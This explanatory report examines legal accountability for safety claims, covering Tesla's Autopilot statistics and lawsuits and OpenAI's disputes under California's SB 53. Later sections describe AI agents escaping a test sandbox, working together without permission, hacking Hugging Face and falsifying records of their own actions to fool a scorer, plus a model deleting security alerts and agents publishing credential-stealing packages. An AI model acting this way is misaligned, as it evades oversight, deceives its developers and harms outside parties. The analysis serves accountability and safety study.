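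In January 2017 NHTSA wrote that Tesla's crash rate had fallen by almost 40% after the company introduced automatic steering. Tesla quoted this figure in its post about Huang's crash. A few weeks after the post, NHTSA said it had not assessed whether the steering system was effective. Quality Control Systems, a consulting firm that sued to get the data, reported in 2019 that most of the cars had incomplete mileage records and that the crash rate had risen among cars with complete ones. Tesla was entitled to trust the regulator's figure at first, but NHTSA's statement gave it good reason to stop using it.

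A fair comparison would use the same kinds of road, the same definition of a crash and cars of similar age. Outsiders cannot make this comparison without mileage figures for each type of road, which Tesla holds. In November 2025 Tesla began publishing more detailed figures for Full Self-Driving, with separate definitions of major and minor collisions.

### What investors have to prove

Pension funds that owned Tesla shares sued the company and Musk over statements made between 2019 and 2023 about the safety, abilities and progress of its self-driving technology. They relied mainly on Rule 10b-5, which required them to identify a material statement that was false or misleading when made, and to show that the speaker intended to deceive or was deliberately reckless ("scienter").

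American courts treat a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the total mix of available information. For an event that might not happen, they consider both its probability and its size. A fault that makes Autopilot misread the lanes at one exit matters a great deal to people who drive past it, but might be too small to be material to investors in a company as large as Tesla. It would be material if it threatened a nationwide recall or the robotaxi business, on which Tesla's share price partly depends.

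Investors also cannot sue over puffery, meaning praise too vague for any reasonable person to rely on. In September 2024, the federal trial court put "absurdly safe" and "superhuman" in this category, in a ruling that Goodwin's *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025) also summarises. The court excluded Musk's claims that safety "bears out in the statistics" and that serious injuries in a Tesla were "quite rare", because people can check them.

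For opinions the main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had said it believed its contracts were lawful, but the government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can create liability in three situations:

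- the speaker does not actually hold it;
- it contains a false supporting fact, as in "I believe our product is the best because we use a patented technology" when there is no patent;
- it omits facts about the speaker's inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from it.

Most disputes concern the last situation. A company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without asking a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, may mislead investors even if it is sincere. A company does not have to disclose that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior ones, because investors expect some evidence against an opinion. They also read an opinion together with any warnings around it, and expect more care in a formal filing than in casual conversation.

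Suppose Tesla tells investors, "We believe Autopilot makes driving safer." If its analysts had compared crash rates with and without Autopilot on similar roads and most had found a benefit, Tesla could leave out that a minority disagreed. If the analysts had found that the benefit disappeared on similar roads, the statement would probably mislead investors, however firmly Musk believed it. If nobody had made the comparison, a court would have to decide whether investors would expect Tesla to have made it. They probably would, since Tesla publishes crash statistics every quarter.

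### Why the investors lost

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit on 2 December 2025 in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc*. The judges took the safety statements to mean that a driver is safer with the technology than without it, since Tesla had said the system needed "a fully attentive driver". The investors had pointed to technical faults and to how often drivers had to intervene, but neither disproves that claim, because a system that makes frequent mistakes can still help an attentive driver. The comparison of similar roads would have tested the claim better, but investors cannot make it without Tesla's data, and they must plead specific facts before a court will order a company to hand over its records.

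Musk had also called the technology "capable of zero intervention drives". The judges held that this did not suggest full autonomy, because he had said that he still had to intervene. Two weeks later, the DMV found that "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled buyers despite Tesla's warnings. The two decisions are compatible because a court assumes that a reasonable investor considers a remark in context, whereas the DMV was protecting people who might see only a product name. The DMV could also act without proving intent.

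At least four of Musk's eight statements about timing were plainly opinions, and the investors had not shown that he disbelieved them or that they were misleading under *Omnicare*. The investors' best evidence came from Tesla's dealings with the California DMV. According to a DMV memo of a March 2021 call, Tesla's director of Autopilot software said one of Musk's tweets did not match "engineering reality". The judges replied that letters from late 2020 and March 2021 could not show that earlier statements were false when made, and that Tesla had never told the DMV the timeline was impossible. That reasoning is reasonable for the earlier forecasts, but it would not protect an executive who repeated a forecast after hearing that the engineers doubted it.

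The investors also failed to show scienter, which required facts supporting an inference of fraud or deliberate recklessness at least as strong as any innocent explanation. Tesla had repeatedly warned that development might go more slowly than planned. The investors could not connect Musk's close involvement in engineering to any particular fact he had learned, and his need for cash to buy Twitter was an innocent reason to sell shares.

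Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reports that the judges refused to rehear the investors' case. Their decision establishes only that the investors had not alleged enough to continue, not that Musk's statements were accurate. It is also unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

### When an old claim needs correcting

The investors had to show that a statement was false when made. A company may also have a duty to correct or update an earlier statement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reminds companies of both duties in guidance quoted in Allen Matkins' *Does The SEC Have A Duty To Correct Its Cybersecurity Statement?*. The SEC's example of when to correct a statement is when a company discovers contradictory information that existed when it made the statement.

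Pyun's *Updating the Duty to Update* notes that no securities statute contains the duty to update and that courts have produced contradictory standards for it. Many courts ask whether investors would still treat the statement as current, or "alive", as Akin Gump puts it. Some courts are reluctant to go further because, as a judge explained in an opinion on Open Casebook, the United States does not have "a system of continuous disclosure".

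In April 2019 Musk told investors he felt "very confident" that Tesla would have robotaxis the following year. If he believed this and had a reasonable basis for it, he had nothing to correct when 2020 ended without them. Courts disagree on whether he should have updated the forecast during 2020, once Tesla knew it would miss the date. A published crash rate is different because it describes the past. If Tesla found that a software fault had omitted 50 crashes from last quarter's count, the figure would have been wrong from the start. Tesla would have a legal duty to correct it if the difference was material to investors, and a moral duty to tell drivers even if it was not.

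### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla fared worse before a jury in a crash case than before the judges in the investor suit. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car ran through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

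Before the trial, the judge dismissed a claim for negligent misrepresentation, leaving claims about the car's design and Tesla's warnings, so the jury did not rule directly on whether Tesla's advertising was false. But the plaintiffs used Tesla's public statements to explain why McGee trusted the car, and he testified that he had expected it to brake for an obstacle. On appeal, the plaintiffs argue that the jury could conclude that Tesla had misled him about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). A claim too vague for an investor to sue over can therefore still help to show that a warning was inadequate.

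The case also exposed a serious failure in how Tesla handled crash data. Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla's servers a file of video and sensor records, but Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it could not find the file. After the plaintiffs' expert recovered a copy from the car's computer, Tesla found the file on its servers. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and had not thought the data was there. The verdict did not decide whether that was true. Even an honest mistake is serious when a company tells a bereaved family that it has nothing and no one else can check its servers. The company should describe where it searched, and search again if the car's design suggests that the data should exist.

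Tesla asked the Eleventh Circuit to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 9 November 2026). It has also stressed that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, according to a Chinese news report, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (快科技, 2026). If the court upholds the verdict, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million.

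Tesla has settled other cases before a jury could decide them. Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died when his Model S hit a parked fire engine in California at 70 mph, about 12 minutes after he turned on Autopilot. In *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), a judge in the Northern District of California let his family's misrepresentation claims continue, partly because the name "Autopilot" could plausibly mislead, but dismissed their claim that Tesla had concealed facts. Tesla argued that Mendoza had ignored the manual, repeated warnings from the car and the flashing lights ahead. It settled on undisclosed terms, according to *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Fatal Crash Into Fire Truck*.

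### Late reports to the regulator

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's crash reports under the standing order. Tesla had submitted many of them several months after the crashes, although the order required them within one or five days. Tesla told NHTSA that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and had since been fixed. NHTSA sought to determine the cause and extent of the problem, and whether any reports were still missing.

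Tesla's explanation may be correct, and a software fault is less serious than a decision to withhold reports. But a company that learns of such a fault should also check every statistic it has published using the same data. If the fault also hid crashes from Tesla's quarterly statistics, which nobody has shown, Tesla would need to correct those statistics.

### Suits against car owners in China

Tesla has been much more aggressive with some of its critics in China. The Associated Press found that Tesla had sued at least six car owners there who had complained publicly about faults or crashes, as well as at least six bloggers and two news outlets. Tesla won all eleven cases whose verdicts the news agency could establish. Most of the best-known complaints were about brakes, not Autopilot.

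Zhang Yazhou's father crashed the family's Model 3 in February 2021, and she said its brakes had failed. Two months later she climbed onto a Tesla at the Shanghai motor show to protest. Tesla said the car's data showed it had been travelling at 118.5 km/h when her father first braked, and that the brakes had worked. A court later ordered Zhang to apologise publicly and pay Tesla more than $23,000.

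Tesla may well have been right about the brakes, and a false claim of brake failure can do a car maker real damage. Chinese law has no equivalent of the American actual malice rule, so Tesla did not have to show that Zhang knew she was wrong. This is hard on car owners, who can describe what happened in the car but usually need the manufacturer's data to prove why. A company that wants to correct a customer should first give her the complete data and let an independent engineer examine the car. In April 2021, Tesla released some data from Zhang's crash, but Tesla chose which data to publish, and Zhang objected that it had done so without her consent.

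## GPT-5.3-Codex: a disputed charge of breaking California's AI safety law

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of breaking a safety rule that OpenAI had written for itself. SB 53, a California law that had taken effect a month earlier, requires the largest AI developers to publish such rules and follow them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the rule, and no court or regulator has publicly decided who was right.

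### What SB 53 requires

California's legislators passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". Developers write their own safety standards and must keep to them; the state sets none.

The law covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a model, or started to, with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large ones, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things:

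- how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reduces that risk;
- how it reviews those measures before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
- how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to serious incidents;
- how it manages the danger that a model used in-house will get around its oversight.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping control.

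A developer can rewrite its framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the other steps it took under the framework. This summary can be part of a system card. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can be up to $1 million per violation. A separate duty to report incidents to the state applies only to a narrow class of serious events.

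### The ban on false statements

Under SB 53, no frontier developer may say anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks its models pose or about how it manages them. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework.

The ban covers statements about risk, such as "our model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon", and about managing it, such as "we monitor all internal use". Because it covers "misleading" statements, it includes half-truths. For example, a developer that announced "we tested the model for dangerous autonomy and found none" would mislead people if it knew the test could not have detected any. The word "materially" should exclude trivial mistakes, such as the wrong date for a test. The ban can apply to a tweet or a comment to a reporter as well as to official documents, and the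 state does not have to show that an investor lost money.

SB 53 makes an exception for what a developer says in good faith, if it was also "reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions. An executive who sincerely says that the framework was followed, but never checked, fails the reasonableness condition, and one who gives a defensible account that he privately disbelieves fails the good faith condition. The exception protects speakers much less than the actual malice rule in defamation, and somewhat resembles the securities rule on opinions.

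The good-faith exception was not in the bill when the committee first approved it by 10 votes to 0. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators added it later to meet opponents' concerns and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exception covers only a developer's statements, so a developer that breaks its own framework commits a separate violation that good faith does not excuse.

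### The charge and the reply

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, an agent that writes software and can work on long tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was more cautious, stating that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of High capability but was treating the model as High because it could not rule it out.

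OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards "against misalignment" when the company deploys a model with that rating internally on a large scale. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

OpenAI had already written in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous"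 to him.

### Which claims could be proved false

The dispute contains four claims, and different evidence would settle each.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework required misalignment safeguards for this model | Interpretation of a text | The wording, and OpenAI's drafts from 2025 |
| OpenAI did not have those safeguards in place | Measurable fact | Records of what was running in February 2026 |
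| The model lacked long-range autonomy | Expert judgement | Better tests and an agreed threshold |
| OpenAI broke SB 53 | Legal conclusion | A court |

The disputed rule is in a table with separate columns for the capability a model has reached, the resulting risks and the required safeguards. The safeguards column has no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the risk column, where OpenAI describes how a model might get past its sandboxing and monitoring. But OpenAI can point out that the safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", which suggests that each safeguard is meant for a particular risk. If that risk arises only with long-range autonomy, a model without such autonomy would not need the safeguard.

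The critics still have the better reading. In the safeguards column, OpenAI limited safeguards against misuse to external deployment and those against misalignment to large-scale internal deployment. It could have added autonomy as a condition there. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is rated High in any category. If OpenAI meant the cybersecurity rule to apply only to autonomous models, that entry already covered most of those cases. But OpenAI's reading is not absurd, and a 2025 draft that tied the safeguards to autonomy would greatly strengthen it.

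OpenAI came close to agreeing with its critics on the factual claim, so the Midas Project was unlikely to be proved wrong about it. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but it reviewed that use only afterwards, so the monitoring could not stop a model from doing harm. OpenAI wrote that this was not adequate for the kind of safeguards report it would need for internal deployment.

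The evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a public benchmark, and on the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log file and used the key to delete the alerts. It had been told to attack the network, so this was not misalignment, but a misaligned model could use the same skill against OpenAI's monitoring. A US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours on difficult tasks.

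On the other hand, GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. It also abandoned some of Irregular's other challenges, often by giving up or asking for a hint, contrary to its instructions. OpenAI's simulated networks were also easier to attack than a well-defended real network.

Experts could disagree in good faith about what this shows. OpenAI's use of two standards of proof in one document is harder to justify. OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because the proxy tests had not demonstrated any. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had warned that the model's improved capacity for sabotage might weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was of that kind.

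### "Confident in our compliance"

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Working out whether that statement could itself violate SB 53 takes several steps.

OpenAI is a large frontier developer, so both parts of the ban apply to it. The sentence is also about a subject the ban covers, because a developer cannot comply with SB 53 without following its framework. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* designates itself, not the Preparedness Framework, as the framework California requires. It is unclear whether this was already the case in February. If it was, OpenAI could have broken the Preparedness Framework without breaching its legal duty to follow its framework. The ban on misleading statements about managing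 catastrophic risk would still apply, whichever document OpenAI meant.

The next question is whether the sentence was false or misleading. "Confident" describes a state of mind, and OpenAI may well have been confident, but listeners would also assume that it had a sound basis for its confidence. The spokesperson also said that the model had completed OpenAI's "full testing and governance process", a claim that is easier to check. If the framework required safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place, that claim gave a false impression too. Either statement would probably be material, because it concerned protection against a model that escapes control.

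The attorney general's best case would begin with the unconditional wording of the safeguards column. OpenAI announced its narrower reading on the day it released the model, when the broader one would have been inconvenient. It had no reliable test for the ability its reading depended on, and the experts who confirmed its view were its own. If internal messages showed that staff had read the rule as the critics did until the release date approached, OpenAI would have trouble showing that it acted in good faith.

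OpenAI's best defense is that it had published the disputed wording, its interpretation of that wording, the weakness of its autonomy tests and the limits of its monitoring before the Midas Project accused it. Anyone could compare its interpretation with the text. A company trying to deceive the public would be unlikely to publish the sentence about inadequate monitoring that its critics needed for their case.

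On the public evidence, OpenAI would probably escape a charge of making a false statement, because its reading of the framework is weak but arguable and it gave its reasons openly. A charge of breaking the framework would be more dangerous, because OpenAI could have interpreted the rule in good faith and still have broken it. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by adding six words about autonomy to the framework before the release and publishing its reasons, and SB 53 would have allowed this. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, made a similar point, calling the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

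### What has happened since

In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. By early December 2026 it had not announced an SB 53 case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Johnston revived the charge in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two newer models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the model involved "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". His remark raises a fair question about the newer models, but it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy five months earlier. In the July article, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, although in February she had called OpenAI's safety commitments legally binding.

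Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, an older statute that covers all kinds of business. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has been open about its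 efforts to fix the problem.

News reports of the suit do not mention the February dispute. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) puts the penalty at $2,500 per violation, a small fraction of SB 53's maximum, though courts can count many violations of the older law. That law also lacks SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which may make it attractive to prosecutors challenging a company's safety claims.

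OpenAI promised in February to make its intended meaning explicit in a future version of the framework. It was still preparing another version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI had called the sentence ambiguous and says it knows what the sentence should mean, so six months is a long time to leave it in place.

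### Fortune's changes to its story

*Fortune* amended its article on 10 February, the day it appeared. It changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, moved the company's denial higher and clarified what OpenAI had said about the ambiguous wording. A dated note at the end lists these changes but does not give the old headline. The news aggregator AllMind still has a version of it, *OpenAI appears to have violated California’s AI safety law*, which adds "watchdog claims" only at the end.

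*Fortune* was right to change the headline, and to do so within hours. The old headline was not plainly false, because it attributed the charge, but the attribution came in the last two words, and many readers would not get that far. "Appears to have violated" sounds like the result of an inquiry, but no authority had examined the allegation, and OpenAI had already published its answer.

Nolan still wrote in her own voice that OpenAI's framework "requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk", which was the point in dispute. Moving the denial higher in the article does not help much if the writer then decides the question against the company. It would have been better to print the rule, which is short, alongside the passage about autonomy so readers could compare them.

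Readers deciding how far to trust each interpretation also needed to know that the critics and OpenAI were already in conflict. Nolan introduced Calvin's comment as an example of disagreement among "safety researchers", but Calvin is a lawyer whose organisation, Encode, had sponsored SB 53. OpenAI had served subpoenas on Encode and the Midas Project during its litigation with Elon Musk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Calvin called this intimidation, while OpenAI said it was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. None of this makes the critics' reading wrong, and anyone can check it against the framework.

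### Whether the clause discourages candour

Some critics of SB 53 object that its ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to say less about catastrophic risk, since a developer cannot be penalised for a statement it never made. The pressure to stay silent may be greatest on executives whose honest views differ from the prevailing view, because others are more likely to call those views unreasonable.

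Supporters reply that companies already had many reasons to avoid the subject, and that under SB 53 they can no longer stay completely silent. A large developer has to publish its framework and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a model. The exception protects honest and reasonable mistakes in those documents. This reply is good for system cards but weaker for interviews and posts, which no law requires.

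The February dispute gives the objection some support. OpenAI's frank remark about its monitoring became the best evidence against the company, and a cautious lawyer might delete such a remark next time. Companies may be even more tempted to make vaguer promises. In its section on mitigations, the Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI to "appropriate safety mitigations", and it would be very difficult to prove that the company had broken that commitment. SB 53 punishes developers for breaking specific promises but does little to make them offer any. Regulators could reduce these incentives by treating prompt disclosure of a doubt as strong evidence of good faith.

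New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now closely follows California's ban on false or misleading statements. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to *knowingly* make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents it required. Amendments in 2026 replaced much of that text with language modelled on SB 53, including the protection for reasonable statements made in good faith. New York could now win a case against a company in OpenAI's position by showing that the company's reading of its own framework was unreasonable, whereas the original wording would have required proof that the company knew its reading was wrong. New York can also fine a repeat offender up to $3 million per violation, three times California's maximum.

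## The Hugging Face breach: an incident California's reporting rule did not cover

SB 53 also requires developers to report their most serious incidents to the state. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. A California official later said the breach had not triggered the duty to report. OpenAI still published far more than SB 53 would have required it to disclose to anyone. It also decided which dates outside investigators could examine and which questions they could not pursue.

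### Six weeks of disclosure

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach, announcing on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a hacked company may have to notify people before it can find out who attacked it. Hugging Face handled this well by describing what it had seen and leaving the attacker's identity open.

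*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives OpenAI's own chronology. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own systems. On 20 July it linked its findings to the attack on Hugging Face and notified Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. During a test of their hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, the models had reached the internet, worked together without permission and broken into Hugging Face.

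OpenAI announced the connection only a day after making it, but the announcement left many questions open. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date for it, Fortune (2026) reported. Later in July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report and OpenAI added seven points to its original statement. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that such changes are not a failure if the company dates them, because readers can then see what it knew at each stage.

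On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety research groups, published a 91-page analysis the same day.

In July OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Most already had the right answers but wrongly expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's explanation was a reasonable guess, but some news stories presented this day-old theory as the motive.

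### What counts as a critical safety incident

Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four kinds:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
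- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report needs only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more afterwards is allowed but not required to file an amended report. NHTSA's rule for car crashes requires such updates.

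Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services can pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027, it must also publish an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information. If OpenAI had reported the breach under SB 53, the public might have learned only that a developer had reported an incident.

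Legislators narrowed the definition in the final amendments, which added the condition that a loss of control or a theft of weights must cause death or injury, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. An earlier press release on the California State Senate website had described the duty as covering "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", a description that easily fits the Hugging Face breach.

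### "Did not meet the threshold"

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

He was clearly right about the three categories that require harm. The breach injured nobody. SB 53 also counts damage to intangible property, which could include data, but nobody has suggested losses near the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk.

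The category on deception is harder to rule out. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its conditions in July and found each one uncertain. They noted that nothing then public showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR supplied that evidence in August. Agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified entries. The agents tried to fool a scorer they expected to read those records. They were mistaken about the scorer, but SB 53 refers to techniques used "to subvert" monitoring and does not require them to work.

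SB 53's exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI either. It applies only to an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exception too broadly when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running.

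The remaining requirement is materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", locked away the model chiefly responsible and put its largest planned training run of that type on hold, which suggests it thought the risk had changed. Arnold and Llerena had already argued that an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries is far from mass casualties. Snow has a better argument from the wording of the statute, which requires the model's use of *deception* to demonstrate the increased risk. All the successful falsification that METR found consisted of small tests. The hacking was far more alarming, but the definition does not cover hacking by itself.

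Snow's conclusion is therefore the better reading, though not certain, and he reached it 16 days before METR published the evidence on deception. It is also unclear whether SB 53 covered the internal model behind most of the attack at all. The law applies only to models above its computing threshold, and OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train that model. It did say that the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that powered about 5% of the agents involved.

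A developer would have to settle all these points within 15 days, mostly with evidence only it holds. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because a report is meant to produce the information needed to judge the risk. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, so any report would have been due by 4 August, before METR's researchers had made their second visit to OpenAI's offices.

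### The European and New York rules

OpenAI did report the breach to the European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains why it was debatable whether even the EU's rules required this. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but its definition of a serious incident comes from the rules for finished AI systems. The only part of that definition that might cover the breach is "serious harm to property", and lawyers tend to read "property" as physical objects.

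The European Commission has tried to fill the gap. Under both its guidelines and the code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, serious incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither document binds a court. The Commission's examples of such breaches include cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies itself to an outside system. LawAI argues that the word "self" implies a model can be the attacker in a reportable breach as well as the target.

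The AI Act also applies mainly to models on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to release the internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale on 9 July, after the tests had begun but before the agents broke into Hugging Face. LawAI thinks that Sol's part in the attack is the most natural basis for the duty to report, and that once the duty applied, OpenAI had to describe the internal model's role as well. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not require a report.

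Article 73 of the AI Act places a separate reporting duty on providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment or in medical devices. That duty does not cover a research model in a laboratory test. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. It would not have covered the breach anyway, because it defines a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law. Illinois also uses that definition.

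| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or deception of the developer showing materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
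| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach to which the model contributed, directly or indirectly | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach; 2 to 15 days for other harms | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, in confidence | Nothing automatically |
| Article 73, EU AI Act | A serious incident caused by a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Nothing automatically |
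| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | As in SB 53 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Nothing automatically |

The code's five-day limit is demanding but realistic, because it applies to a first report that the developer can add to later. OpenAI had enough information for a public statement after one day.

The European duty still depends heavily on how a developer interprets it. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. The incident sounds at least as much like a cybersecurity breach as many events that companies routinely report, and nobody outside OpenAI has explained why the company treated it differently.

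### What OpenAI's staff had seen

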